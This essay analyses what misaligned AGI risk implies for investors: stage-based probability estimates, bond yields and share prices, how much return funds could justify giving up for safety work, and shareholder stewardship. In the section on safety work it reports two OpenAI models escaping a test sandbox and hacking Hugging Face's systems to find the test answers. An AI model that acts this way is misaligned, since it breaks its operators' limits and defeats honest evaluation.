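### Long chains and short chains

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, with a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. By Silver's reasoning, his chance of passing the last two should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

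Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, called this sort of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting almost any event into stages can make it look unlikely, for three reasons. When people judge a late stage, they fail to assume that the earlier ones happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the overall probability even if that stage is almost certain to happen.

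Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, that the alternative routes were much less likely than the main one, and that it was too early to call the method a fallacy without more examples of how well it works. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

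As The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains, people sometimes judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. A vivid story about AGI arriving, turning on its makers and wiping out the stock market might therefore seem more plausible than its parts justify. Writing down a separate number for each of the three parts makes that mistake harder to make.

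Avoiding high probabilities causes only a limited error when there are three factors. If someone's estimate of each factor is 10% too low, the product is 27% too low. With six factors it would be 47% too low, and with ten it would be 65% too low. Someone who answered 50% to everything would get 12.5% from three factors and 1.6% from six.

A more serious risk here is failing to assume the earlier stages when choosing C. An investor with a B of 10% would be very surprised if misaligned AGI did a trillion dollars of damage. To choose C, they have to imagine being that wrong, which should also weaken their confidence that people would contain the damage. In the table, the row with all three inputs low has a B of 10%, a C of 25% and a D of 0.75%. If the surprise would raise the investor's C to 60%, D should be 1.8%. So 0.75% looks too low for most optimists, unless their reasons for expecting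 containment are unrelated to their reasons for expecting alignment.

The model also leaves out losses from other causes. AI that falls short of AGI could do enormous damage, and so could people who misuse an AGI that does what they want. Leaving these out is reasonable in a model of misaligned AGI, but it means that D isn't the expected loss from AI in general.

Listing routes can cause the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If someone lists 20 independent ways for AGI to go wrong and gives each a 5% chance because 5% seems small, the chance that at least one happens is 64%. If the true figure for each were 0.1%, the chance would be 2%. Overestimating each route in this way could easily inflate B, which covers damage from any misaligned AGI.

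A short chain has a weakness too, because a single number can hide doubtful steps. Sanjay's 50% for B combines three of Carlsmith's premises, about incentives, the difficulty of alignment and the scale of the damage. If the three are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 80% for the product to reach 50%, but Carlsmith gave the one about difficulty only 40%. Someone who accepts 50% for B as a neutral guess might well reject 80% for that premise.

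Splitting C into four outcomes had less effect, raising C from 50% to 60%. With the split, a critic can dispute the 55% chance of a takeover without proposing a whole new value for C.

Froolow's survey suggests that splitting a probability into steps doesn't always lower people's estimates. Respondents gave probabilities for catastrophe overall and for each of the six steps, and the two approaches gave roughly the same answer. Most respondents already thought about AI risk, so they may have worked backwards from a number they had in mind. An investor could run the same check on B by writing down a single figure before looking at its parts. If that figure is 50% and the parts multiply to 21%, the investor should find out which part explains the gap before choosing between the two figures, because the choice changes the expected loss by a factor of more than two.

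## Do market prices already reflect such a loss?

Market prices could already reflect an expected loss of 5% from misaligned AGI without anyone being able to tell. If that loss were spread over 20 years, it would lower share prices by about 4% and raise interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. Both often move by more than that in a month.

An investor would benefit sooner from reducing the danger if market prices already reflect it. Suppose prices are 4% lower because of the danger. If it went away and other investors noticed, a £100bn fund would gain about £4bn straight away. If prices don't reflect the danger, removing it wouldn't change them, and the fund's only gain would be a better chance of still having its money in 20 years.

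### What a 5% expected loss would look like

Suppose that in each of the next 20 years there is the same chance, h, that misaligned AGI wipes out all assets. The chance that the assets survive all 20 years is (1 − h)^20. For that to be 95%:

h = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.26% a year

An investor who cares only about average returns would want an extra 0.26 percentage points a year to hold an asset exposed to this risk.

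The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds. The economist Caleb Maresca uses a baseline of 6%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Adding 0.26 points would raise that by less than a twentieth, which is too little to detect in past returns. If annual share returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference that small would take more than 20,000 years of data.

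The effect on shares could be much larger if bonds survived the disaster. Suppose misaligned AGI wiped out shares and halved people's spending, but governments still repaid their debts. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra pound is worth 16 times as much to someone whose spending has halved. Investors would therefore value bonds as insurance, and shares would have to offer about 4 percentage points a year more than bonds (16 × 0.26).

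But in the central case for C, extinction and takeover account for 88% of the expected loss, and they would destroy bonds as well as shares. A risk that destroys both doesn't affect the gap between their returns, so most of the effect should show up in the general level of interest rates.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly. The paper defines the good case as economic growth of more than 30% a year and the bad case as human extinction.

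People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra pound will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead also have less reason to save, because they won't be there to spend the money. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. ρ measures how much they prefer having money sooner, and includes the chance that they won't be alive later. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, which is fairly normal, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ. A 5% chance of extinction over 20 years is an annual risk of about 0.26%, which raises the real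 rate by about 0.26 points. A confident expectation of explosive growth would therefore show clearly in interest rates, but the effect of this extinction risk would be easy to miss.

The argument also implies that we can learn very little about B, the probability of misalignment, from interest rates. Suppose AGI always brings either enormous wealth or extinction. If AGI arrived, the money from a 20-year bond would be worth almost nothing to its owner either way. If A is 20%, the bond loses up to 20% of its value, which adds up to 1.1 points a year to its yield. If A is 60%, the yield rises by up to 4.6 points. These are upper limits, because AGI that arrived in year 19 wouldn't have had time to make anyone very rich by year 20.

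### The evidence on interest rates

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth, using data from as many as 89 countries. On average, real rates were about half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth. At that ratio, a jump from 1% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points, rather than the 29 points expected if rates rose one-for-one with growth. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since the main analysis excluded cases in which forecasts changed by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10% of the variation in real rate changes.

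The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People clearly respond to news about when they will die, but the changes in life expectancy in these studies were much larger than an annual risk of 0.26% would cause. The closest comparison is with nuclear war. Across 19 countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where they thought a war was more likely, though the correlation is only suggestive.

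The argument about growth may not hold if people mainly want to be richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying. An extra pound could then remain valuable however rich everyone became. In that case, explosive growth wouldn't raise interest rates, although the risk of extinction still would.

The latest version of the paper is from June 2026. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) summarises it as still finding that countries with higher real rates tend to have higher expected and actual growth.

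When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75% in a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. The ten-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

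It's unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September was mostly in real rates rather than expected inflation. In all three models that the economist Tom Lawler compared, much of this year's rise came from higher expected short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Investors might expect higher short-term rates because of AI, or because they expect central banks to keep fighting inflation. Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains most of the rise since the pandemic, and that borrowing to build data centres is probably adding to it. He also thinks that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, and that current rates only rule out a confident expectation of something like 10% or 30% growth soon.

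A risk of 0.26% a year would be much harder to detect. The ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That ten-day rise was larger than the effect of Sanjay's expected loss.

Economists don't agree on whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca's model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises above 20%. This can happen if AI makes the owners of risky assets richer and the people who buy bonds poorer. In an earlier model of Maresca's, interest rates rose as high as 16%. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

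*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works out what AI companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense. In its model, average growth rises from 2% to 7%. With the values above, the Ramsey rule would add 5 percentage points to interest rates. The model adds only 0.5 points to interest rates and 3 points to the equity premium, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Uncertainty about the boom leads people to save more, which holds rates down. The model covers only the benefits of AI, but it shows that investors could expect very large changes without interest rates moving much.

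### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI affects bond yields. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and followed US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. If the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen, but they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

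To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, falls as large as the real ones were rare (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). A second test, which shifted the yields in time relative to the releases, gave weaker evidence (p = 0.080). Over the 30-day window, neither test was significant after the correction.

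They then divided the releases according to whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, but not around the other 13. This difference makes coincidence less likely, because random market movements would be unrelated to the forecasts.

One explanation is that investors became less worried about extinction. In a simple model, the average release would have had to cut 0.098 percentage points from the annual probability that investors assign to either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. These reductions add up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, or about 45% over 20 years, which is hard to believe.

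Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date. Neither is worth anything after extinction, so if extinction became less likely, both should gain the same percentage in price. But at long maturities the ordinary bonds gained more. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that changing fears of extinction can't fully explain the price gains.

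The falls have several other possible explanations. Investors might expect consumption to grow more slowly, or expect AI to enrich wealthy people who save a large share of their gains. AI might also make US government debt safer by raising tax revenue, although the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. They also found little response in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price.

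They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that investors have priced in misaligned AGI. A growing fear of extinction should have pushed yields up.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes how investors' worry about AI could raise the prices of AI companies' shares. If AI might take away people's other income while making AI companies much more profitable, the shares are a form of insurance. High share prices therefore don't necessarily show that investors aren't worried about AI.

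Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents generated most of the paper from an outline of a page and a half. In the model, a typical household can buy shares in public companies but not in the private firms that own much of the AI. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", which raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from public AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by 20%. The household has a risk aversion of 4, so an extra pound is worth about three times as much to it after the singularity as before.

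This table gives share prices as a multiple of annual dividends.

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

When the singularity becomes ten times as likely, the price of AI shares more than doubles, even though the household expects to be poorer if it happens. Other shares also rise, because they pay out more when the household is short of money. A higher chance of extinction lowers both prices, since nobody would be alive to collect the payouts.

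The result depends on AI companies continuing to pay their shareholders after the singularity. They could do so if AI replaces workers but stays within the law, though not if an AI takeover ends property rights. The result also depends on the household being unable to buy private AI firms. If the household could buy them, most of the extra value of public AI shares would disappear.

Chen acknowledges errors in the AI-generated part, including a proposition, wrong as written, about when households would block AI development. The errors don't affect the prices in the table, and the figures for other shares follow from the paper's formula. But the model isn't a test of why AI shares are expensive, and the reason might simply be that investors expect high profits.

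### Why investors might not price the danger

Investors who think a price is wrong can normally make money by betting against it, and their trades help correct it. This doesn't work well for extinction. Suppose a trader thinks the annual risk is 2% and everyone else ignores it. Government bonds look too expensive to the trader, who borrows some and sells them. The trader can't collect a profit if humanity goes extinct, and has to cover the interest on the bonds every year that it doesn't. The bet makes money only if other investors become frightened first and bond prices fall. A takeover with survivors has much the same problem, because no court would enforce the contract.

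The trader could instead borrow money and spend it now. Such borrowing should push interest rates up, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and a few worried people can't move the whole bond market.

Fund managers also have little reason to act on a risk this small. Suppose clients judge a manager after three years. The chance of the disaster in that time is about 0.8%, so more than 99% of the time, a manager who paid for protection would look worse than one who didn't. Prices can still depend on distant events, since investors wait an average of 10 or 20 years for the payments from shares, according to Halperin. But that doesn't mean anyone has carefully estimated the probability of a disaster 15 years away.

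Investors can price a risk more easily when it affects some companies more than others. Chow and colleagues cite two studies of the Cuban Missile Crisis. One found that shares fell further in US companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. The other examined share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors thought the crisis very unlikely to lead to nuclear war. An investor who expected one city to be hit could sell shares in its companies and buy others, but no shares would have offered similar protection against a war that destroyed everything. Share prices overall reacted little, which could mean that investors thought war was unlikely or that they saw no point in selling.

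Share prices are especially hard to interpret because aligned AGI could raise them while misaligned AGI would lower them. Even aligned AGI might lower them if it raised interest rates enough to outweigh the extra profits.

### What prices can rule out

This table shows how each set of inputs from the preceding sections would affect prices if all investors believed it. It treats D as the chance of a total loss within 20 years, and the last column assumes a share that pays out 2% of its price each year.

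| Inputs | D | Added to real interest rates | Effect on share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three low | 0.75% | 0.04 points | −0.6% |
| Original | 5% | 0.26 points | −4% |
| Central | 14.4% | 0.8 points | −12% |
| All three high | 64.8% | 5.1 points | −55% |

Prices are good evidence only that most investors don't believe the estimate in the last row. That belief would add 5.1 points to real interest rates, but the entire ten-year real rate is 2.91%. If investors did believe it, some other force would have to be holding rates down by several points, and shares would have to be worth more than twice their current price without the danger. The central case is harder to rule out, because an extra 0.8 points could easily be part of the recent rise in rates. Prices give no useful guidance on whether D should be 0.75%, 5% or 14.4%.

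Long-term real interest rates are more informative about A, if AGI would bring either extinction or growth of around 30% a year. With a normal real rate of 2%, an A of 20% would imply long-term rates of up to 3.1%, which is close to today's, and an A of 60% would imply up to 6.6%. An investor who uses 60% should therefore believe either that AGI will usually have less dramatic effects than these or that the bond market is wrong. Both are plausible, because AGI could take many years to spread through the economy, and bond investors may have underestimated the pace of AI progress, as most forecasters have.

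## How much return could investors justify giving up?

On the original figures, investors could justify giving up 2.5% of the value of their AI companies for an action that removed a tenth of the danger from misaligned AGI, or 0.25% for one that removed a hundredth. The 25% in Sanjay's table is the limit for an action that removed all of the danger.

### The missing term

An action is worth only as much of the expected loss D as it prevents, so the model needs one more term. Call it r, the fraction of the expected loss that the action would remove. Then:

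Justified sacrifice, as a share of AI holdings = A × B × C × r / E

If r is 10%, investors could justify giving up 5% × 10% / 20%, or 2.5%, of their AI holdings. A fund with £100bn in total and £20bn in AI companies could give up £500m, or £50m if r is 1%. With the central values, D is 14.4%, and the fund could justify giving up 7.2% of its AI holdings if r is 10% and 0.72% if r is 1%.

An action can work by lowering A, B or C. A long delay lowers A, alignment research lowers B, and better ways of containing a misaligned system lower C. Lowering B from 50% to 45%, for example, gives an r of 10%.

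The chance that companies refuse to act shouldn't count against r, because if they refuse, their shareholders don't bear the cost of acting. Suppose a shareholder proposal has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it costs the fund £400m and prevents £500m of expected loss. On average the fund pays £80m and avoids £100m of expected loss, so the proposal is worth supporting as long as the fund spends less than £20m campaigning for it.

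The next table turns the formula round. It shows how large r must be for an action to break even, with E at 20%.

| Cost to AI companies, as a share of their value | All inputs low (D = 0.75%) | Original (D = 5%) | Central (D = 14.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 27% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | impossible | 20% | 7% |
| 25% | impossible | 100% | 35% |

Even investors who think the risk from misaligned AGI is low could justify inexpensive measures to reduce it. But a measure that costs AI companies a quarter of their value, as a long halt to development might, would have to remove a large part of the risk to be worthwhile, even under the central estimates.

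### How much danger could safety work remove?

Nobody can measure r for alignment work yet, because that would mean comparing AGIs built with and without it. But an investor can work out how effective the work would have to be to justify its cost. A 5% expected loss on the $143.3 trillion of financial assets in Dietz and colleagues' study is about $7.2 trillion. If AI companies spent an extra $1bn a year on alignment for 20 years, the $20bn would be worth spending as long as it removed 0.28% of the danger. That $1bn a year is ten times what Sanjay guessed the whole world was spending in 2022.

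That is a low bar, but money doesn't guarantee results. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. Angelo Calvello, a columnist and pension trustee, argues in Institutional Investor that if a lab's own safety testers miss something like this until afterwards, an outside investor can hope to see very little, because investors have no equivalent of an audited financial statement for how a model behaves under stress. An investor might therefore be unable to tell a programme that removes 10% of the danger from one that removes none.

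Sanjay has other doubts. The request may change as it passes from investors to fund managers to executives to engineers, so investors might ask for work on misaligned AGI and get work on biased algorithms. The engineers whom companies move onto alignment may lack the right skills or outlook, and the idea could take years to spread through the financial system. On the other hand, a company is more likely to use safety methods that its own staff have developed.

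An action could also increase the danger, which would make r negative. Sanjay's main worry is that investors who hear how powerful AGI might be will push companies to build it sooner. A campaign with an 80% chance of removing 5% of the danger and a 20% chance of attracting enough money to increase the danger by 15% would remove only 1% on average.

This is probably less of a worry than it was in 2022, because most investors have already heard about AI-related opportunities. In a survey cited in Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), 96% of 800 institutional investors were actively investing in them.

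If the largest AI companies moved a substantial share of their engineers to alignment work, an r between 1% and 10% seems reasonable, though this is little more than a guess. If B is 40%, an r of 10% would lower it to 36%. On the central figures, that range of r would justify giving up between 0.7% and 7% of the AI holdings.

### One loss or one every year?

Sanjay gives the limit as 25 percentage points of return. The calculation supports only a single loss of 25%, but a reader could take the limit to mean 25 points every year, since people usually quote returns per year.

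A single 25% loss would reduce the value of investors' holdings far less than returns that are 25 percentage points lower every year. At a return of 7% a year, £20bn of AI holdings would grow to £77bn in 20 years. A single 25% loss would reduce that to £58bn. With returns 25 percentage points lower every year, the holdings would instead shrink by 18% a year and end up worth less than £400m.

A single loss of 25% equals giving up about 1.4 percentage points of return a year for 20 years, since 0.986 to the power of 20 is about 0.75. If the action removes a tenth of the danger, investors could justify giving up at most about 0.13 points a year, and if it removes a hundredth, just over 0.01 points. Even when a company spreads its costs over many years, shareholders may take the loss at once, because the share price falls as soon as other investors expect lower profits.

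### Savers of different ages

Sanjay imagines a pension scheme with two members, 27-year-old Alice and 63-year-old Bob. If the scheme accepts a loss now to protect its assets over the coming decades, both pay, but Alice gets most of the benefit.

On the original figures, the chance of losing everything is about 0.26% a year. Suppose Alice and Bob each have £100,000 in the scheme. Bob will withdraw his money in four years, and Alice will leave hers in for at least 20. Removing the danger is worth about £1,000 to Bob and £5,000 to Alice. If the scheme charged everyone the full 5%, Alice would break even and Bob would lose £4,000. Together they would break even at a charge of 3%, but Bob would still lose £2,000.

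Sanjay proposes letting each scheme choose how much of this unfairness it will tolerate. At a setting of 50%, an action must bring twice as much benefit as it costs. That would halve the loss appetite from 25% to 12.5%, or from 2.5% to 1.25% for an action that removes a tenth of the danger. The right setting depends on the members' ages, and a scheme whose members have mostly retired might choose a much stricter one.

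Bob would do better if market prices already reflected the danger, because he could then sell at a higher price once the danger fell. Sanjay also questions whether doing nothing is fair. Companies that make money now by creating future dangers already benefit Bob at Alice's expense, so charging Bob might only correct that.

Sanjay considers incentives a bigger problem than fairness, because clients may judge a fund manager long before the benefit arrives. A manager might still accept the loss for fear of being accused of mis-selling. In small surveys Sanjay ran, people expected funds sold as ethical or sustainable to try to improve the world, and said they would be disappointed if the funds only protected their own returns. A manager who accepts a real loss can at least show that the fund tried to improve the world.

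### Who pays?

A fund can get AI companies to pay for safety, in which case all their shareholders share the cost, or it can pay by itself.

On the original figures, an action that removes 1% of the danger is worth about $72bn to all investors. A fund that owns 0.1% of the world's financial assets, including 0.1% of every AI company, would gain about $72m of that, so it should pay at most $72m, whoever else contributes. The fund could therefore support a programme costing up to $72m if it paid alone, or up to $72bn if AI companies bore the cost, because other investors would then pay 99.9% of it.

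Suppose the programme costs $1bn. If the companies pay for it, the fund bears $1m of the cost through its holdings and gains $72m. If the fund pays for it alone, it spends the full $1bn for the same gain. A universal owner therefore has a strong reason to vote for safety work and very little reason to donate to it.

A fund that sells its AI shares also bears the cost alone. It gives up whatever return the shares would have earned, and another investor buys them. Sanjay expects this to have little effect on a company, because it receives no money when its existing shares change hands. Refusing to lend may have more effect, since companies have to replace loans when they fall due, but only if other lenders refuse too.

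Even when companies bear the cost of safety work, someone has to pay to persuade them to do it. Tallarita (2021), in a summary of *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, points out that investors who campaign bear the whole cost while their competitors share the benefit. Index fund managers also compete on low fees, which leaves them little to spend on campaigns, so each may hope that another will run them.

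But campaigns can be cheap. Sanjay gives the example of Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that bought 0.02% of Exxon and spent $12m getting several directors elected to Exxon's board. If a similar campaign won safety measures that cost the companies little, a fund with 0.1% of the world's assets would break even on paying the entire $12m if the measures removed 0.17% of the danger. The free-rider problem is therefore much worse for safety programmes than for the campaigns that lead to them.

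### Rivals, founders and private companies

If careful companies slow down, others may overtake them. Kahan and Rock (2023) warn that competitors' responses could wipe out the benefit of making some companies behave better, leaving universal owners with only the losses.

Suppose the companies that investors can influence account for half of the total danger, and safety work makes them 20% less dangerous. The total then falls by 10%. If rivals expand in response and the danger from them rises by 15%, the total falls by only 2.5%. If the danger from them rises by 20%, the total doesn't fall at all, but the safety work still costs the same.

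How much this matters depends on the action and on who the rivals are. Slowing down gives rivals a chance to take customers and staff, whereas publishing an alignment method could make them safer too. A universal owner probably holds shares in listed rivals and so recovers some of the lost profit, but it may recover nothing if the rivals are private labs.

New rivals can't easily emerge, because advanced AI needs so much computing power. The US hosts 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosts most of the rest, according to Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams of Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the UN-backed investor network. Displacement within the US, or from the US to China, could still be large.

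Investors may also lack the votes to make a company act. Sanjay puts founders' ownership of large companies at only 7%, but Tallarita found that a founder or another main shareholder had a significant stake in half of the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500. In most of those companies, that person held the most votes. Someone with most of their wealth in one company has little reason to sacrifice its profits for the sake of a pension fund's other holdings.

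Private companies are even harder to influence. Calvello notes that investors in private AI labs generally lack the votes and engagement rights of public shareholders. Those who invest through a private equity fund know only what the fund's managers choose to tell them.

Corporate law is another obstacle. Kahan and Rock explain that it focuses on the single firm, which conflicts with asking a company to lose money to benefit its shareholders' other investments. In the London Business School podcast episode *What is universal ownership, and why it matters for business*, Gosling also discusses how hard it is for universal owners to impose losses on one company to help others.

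Investors often get round this by arguing that a change would benefit the company itself. Condon doubts that this is their real reason when they ask oil companies to cut emissions. The argument is easier to make with AI. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* gives the example of Google, which lost $100bn of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. The risk of such losses may justify checking products more carefully, but a company run only for its own profits would do much less than a universal owner wants.

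### Coal, oil and AGI

Similar calculations for climate change are more complete than the AGI model because they start with a specific action.

| | Coal (Sanjay) | Oil (Condon) | AGI (Sanjay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 100 coal plants not built | Exxon and Chevron cut emissions by 40% | More safety work |
| Cost | Fossil fuel returns fall from 8% to 4.3% a year | $6.3bn to BlackRock | No estimate |
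| Benefit | About $10 trillion worldwide | $9.7bn to BlackRock | Up to 5% of the portfolio |

The coal action would lower the portfolio's overall return by about 0.09 percentage points, which implies that fossil fuel companies make up about 2.4% of the portfolio. The model counts only the benefits that reach the portfolio, and Sanjay finds that these probably exceed the cost.

But the result depends heavily on the damage assumed for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Sanjay uses $2,387 and mentions estimates from −$13 (a slight benefit) to $3,000. At $100, the $10 trillion would fall to about $420bn. Sanjay also assumes that nuclear plants would supply the missing electricity, and acknowledges that this may be too favourable.

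Condon's calculation leaves less room for error. BlackRock receives only about 2.5% of the $385bn benefit to the world, and its profit is $3.4bn. That profit would disappear if other oil producers replaced a little over a third of the emissions that the two companies cut.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) argues that such incentives are weak, partly because investors care much less than society does about the distant future. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the economy, and an action would prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100, of which the fund's share is $10bn. At a discount rate of 2–3% a year, which most experts consider right for society, the fund would pay between $1bn and $2bn in 2023 for that action. At 7%, roughly the stock market's discount rate, it would pay no more than $55m.

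Discounting weakens the AGI case much less, because D is a share of a growing fund, whereas Tallarita's $10bn is a fixed sum in the future. A £100bn fund that earned 7% a year would be worth £387bn after 20 years. Losing all of it then, discounted at 7%, is the same as losing £100bn today. Expressing the loss as a percentage therefore already allows for the discount rate, at least if the fund reinvests its payouts.

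Tallarita also objects that index funds own too little in the poorer countries that climate change will hurt most. That objection matters less here too, since an AI takeover would destroy assets everywhere.

Tallarita's point that one manager's funds can have conflicting interests is harder to answer. In a simulation, a cut in emissions costs oil companies $1 trillion and benefits all other companies by $1.2 trillion. State Street's S&P 500 fund, with $411.5bn of assets, gains $2.6bn. Its energy fund has only $25.3bn of assets but loses $4.2bn, because it owns none of the companies that benefit. State Street must act in the interests of each fund's investors, so it can't make one fund's investors pay for the other's gain.

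The same conflict would arise over AI. Suppose an action costs AI companies 1% of their value and reduces the danger by a tenth. On the original figures, the reduction is worth 0.5% to every fund. A fund with 20% in AI companies loses 0.2% on those holdings, for a net gain of 0.3%. A technology fund invested entirely in AI companies loses 1%, for a net loss of 0.5%. The same manager could easily run both funds. Condon observes that pension funds mostly avoid this conflict because all their members own the same mix of assets, although they still have the problem of Alice and Bob.

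### Would collusion pay better?

The commenter who raised collusion under Sanjay's post gave the example of an industry with profit margins of 10%. If all the companies raised prices by 10% and kept their customers, their profits would double. They could also agree to do less research or not to compete for workers. Each company would normally be tempted to undercut the others, but less so if they all had the same owners. The commenter thought investors would gain much more, and with more certainty, from collusion than from a small share of the benefit of lower emissions.

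Common ownership is widespread enough for this to matter. According to Felix Mormann's Jotwell review of Condon's article, any two competitors in an industry now have a more than 90% chance of sharing a shareholder that owns at least 5% of each.

Sanjay replied that companies already have an incentive to form cartels, and that universal owners would lose money elsewhere in their portfolios when customers had less to spend. The commenter objected that the people who buy McDonald's hamburgers aren't in anyone's portfolio, so investors would ignore much of the harm.

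Collusion among AI companies could easily be worth more to the fund than safety. If it raised the value of the fund's £20bn of AI holdings by 10%, the fund would gain £2bn, compared with £500m from removing a tenth of the danger. But the fund also owns many of the companies that buy AI. If those companies paid three-quarters of the extra cost, the fund's net gain from collusion would be only £500m. Sanjay's answer therefore works fairly well for products that businesses buy, but less well for consumer products.

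The commenter also expected regulators to intervene, but warned that existing rules mainly target mergers and agreements between competitors, and that investors who own shares in several competitors can reduce competition without either. Sanjay agreed that the rules would have to change but thought there would be plenty of time to change them. Regulators would find AI agreements hard to judge, because an agreement to do less research could be an attempt to avoid competition, a sensible safety measure, or both.

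### What investors do about AI

Investors have begun to question companies about AI, but mostly about bias, privacy, jobs and energy use. Calvello argues that these "responsible AI" questions are separate from whether systems will behave as intended as they become more powerful, and that investors have almost no procedures for checking whether they will.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held six roundtables with the 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries, and most worked in teams that deal with listed companies as shareholders. They discussed which aims and actions to pursue and what help they would need, which suggests that few had settled on a plan. The report is mostly about listed shares, so it is less useful on private AI labs.

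In February 2026, Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. Two smaller public funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, did. Both treat AI as a risk to individual companies. San Francisco's fund generally won't vote against directors over AI unless poor oversight has already caused material harm to shareholders. Waiting for harm might work for a data leak, but shareholders would no longer be able to vote after an AI takeover.

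Some European investors go further. Railpen may vote against the responsible director if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" from AI and poor governance. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, wants companies to consider risks to people and society as well as to the business, including risks related to human oversight and control. The asset manager L&G asks companies to make a board member or committee accountable for AI.

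Railpen is the clearest case of a universal owner applying the idea to AI, but its framework covers only short- and medium-term risks. Railpen calls the long-term risks "virtually unknown" and promises to monitor them. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) separates risks to single companies from risks that affect assets across sectors or countries. Misaligned AGI is a risk of the second kind, and few voting policies cover it.

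Shareholders voted on 18 AI-related proposals in 2025. Majority Action reports that eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%. Climate proposals have done better. Condon describes 18 proposals from 2017 that asked fossil fuel and utility companies to examine how they would fare if the world limited warming to two degrees. They averaged 41% support, and three passed.

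AI proposals may catch up as investors become more worried. In a poll at a PRI event in London, 66% of respondents thought AI could do at least as much harm as climate change over the next five years. But Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams report that investors were largely absent from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, even though governments there wanted better evidence about the risks.

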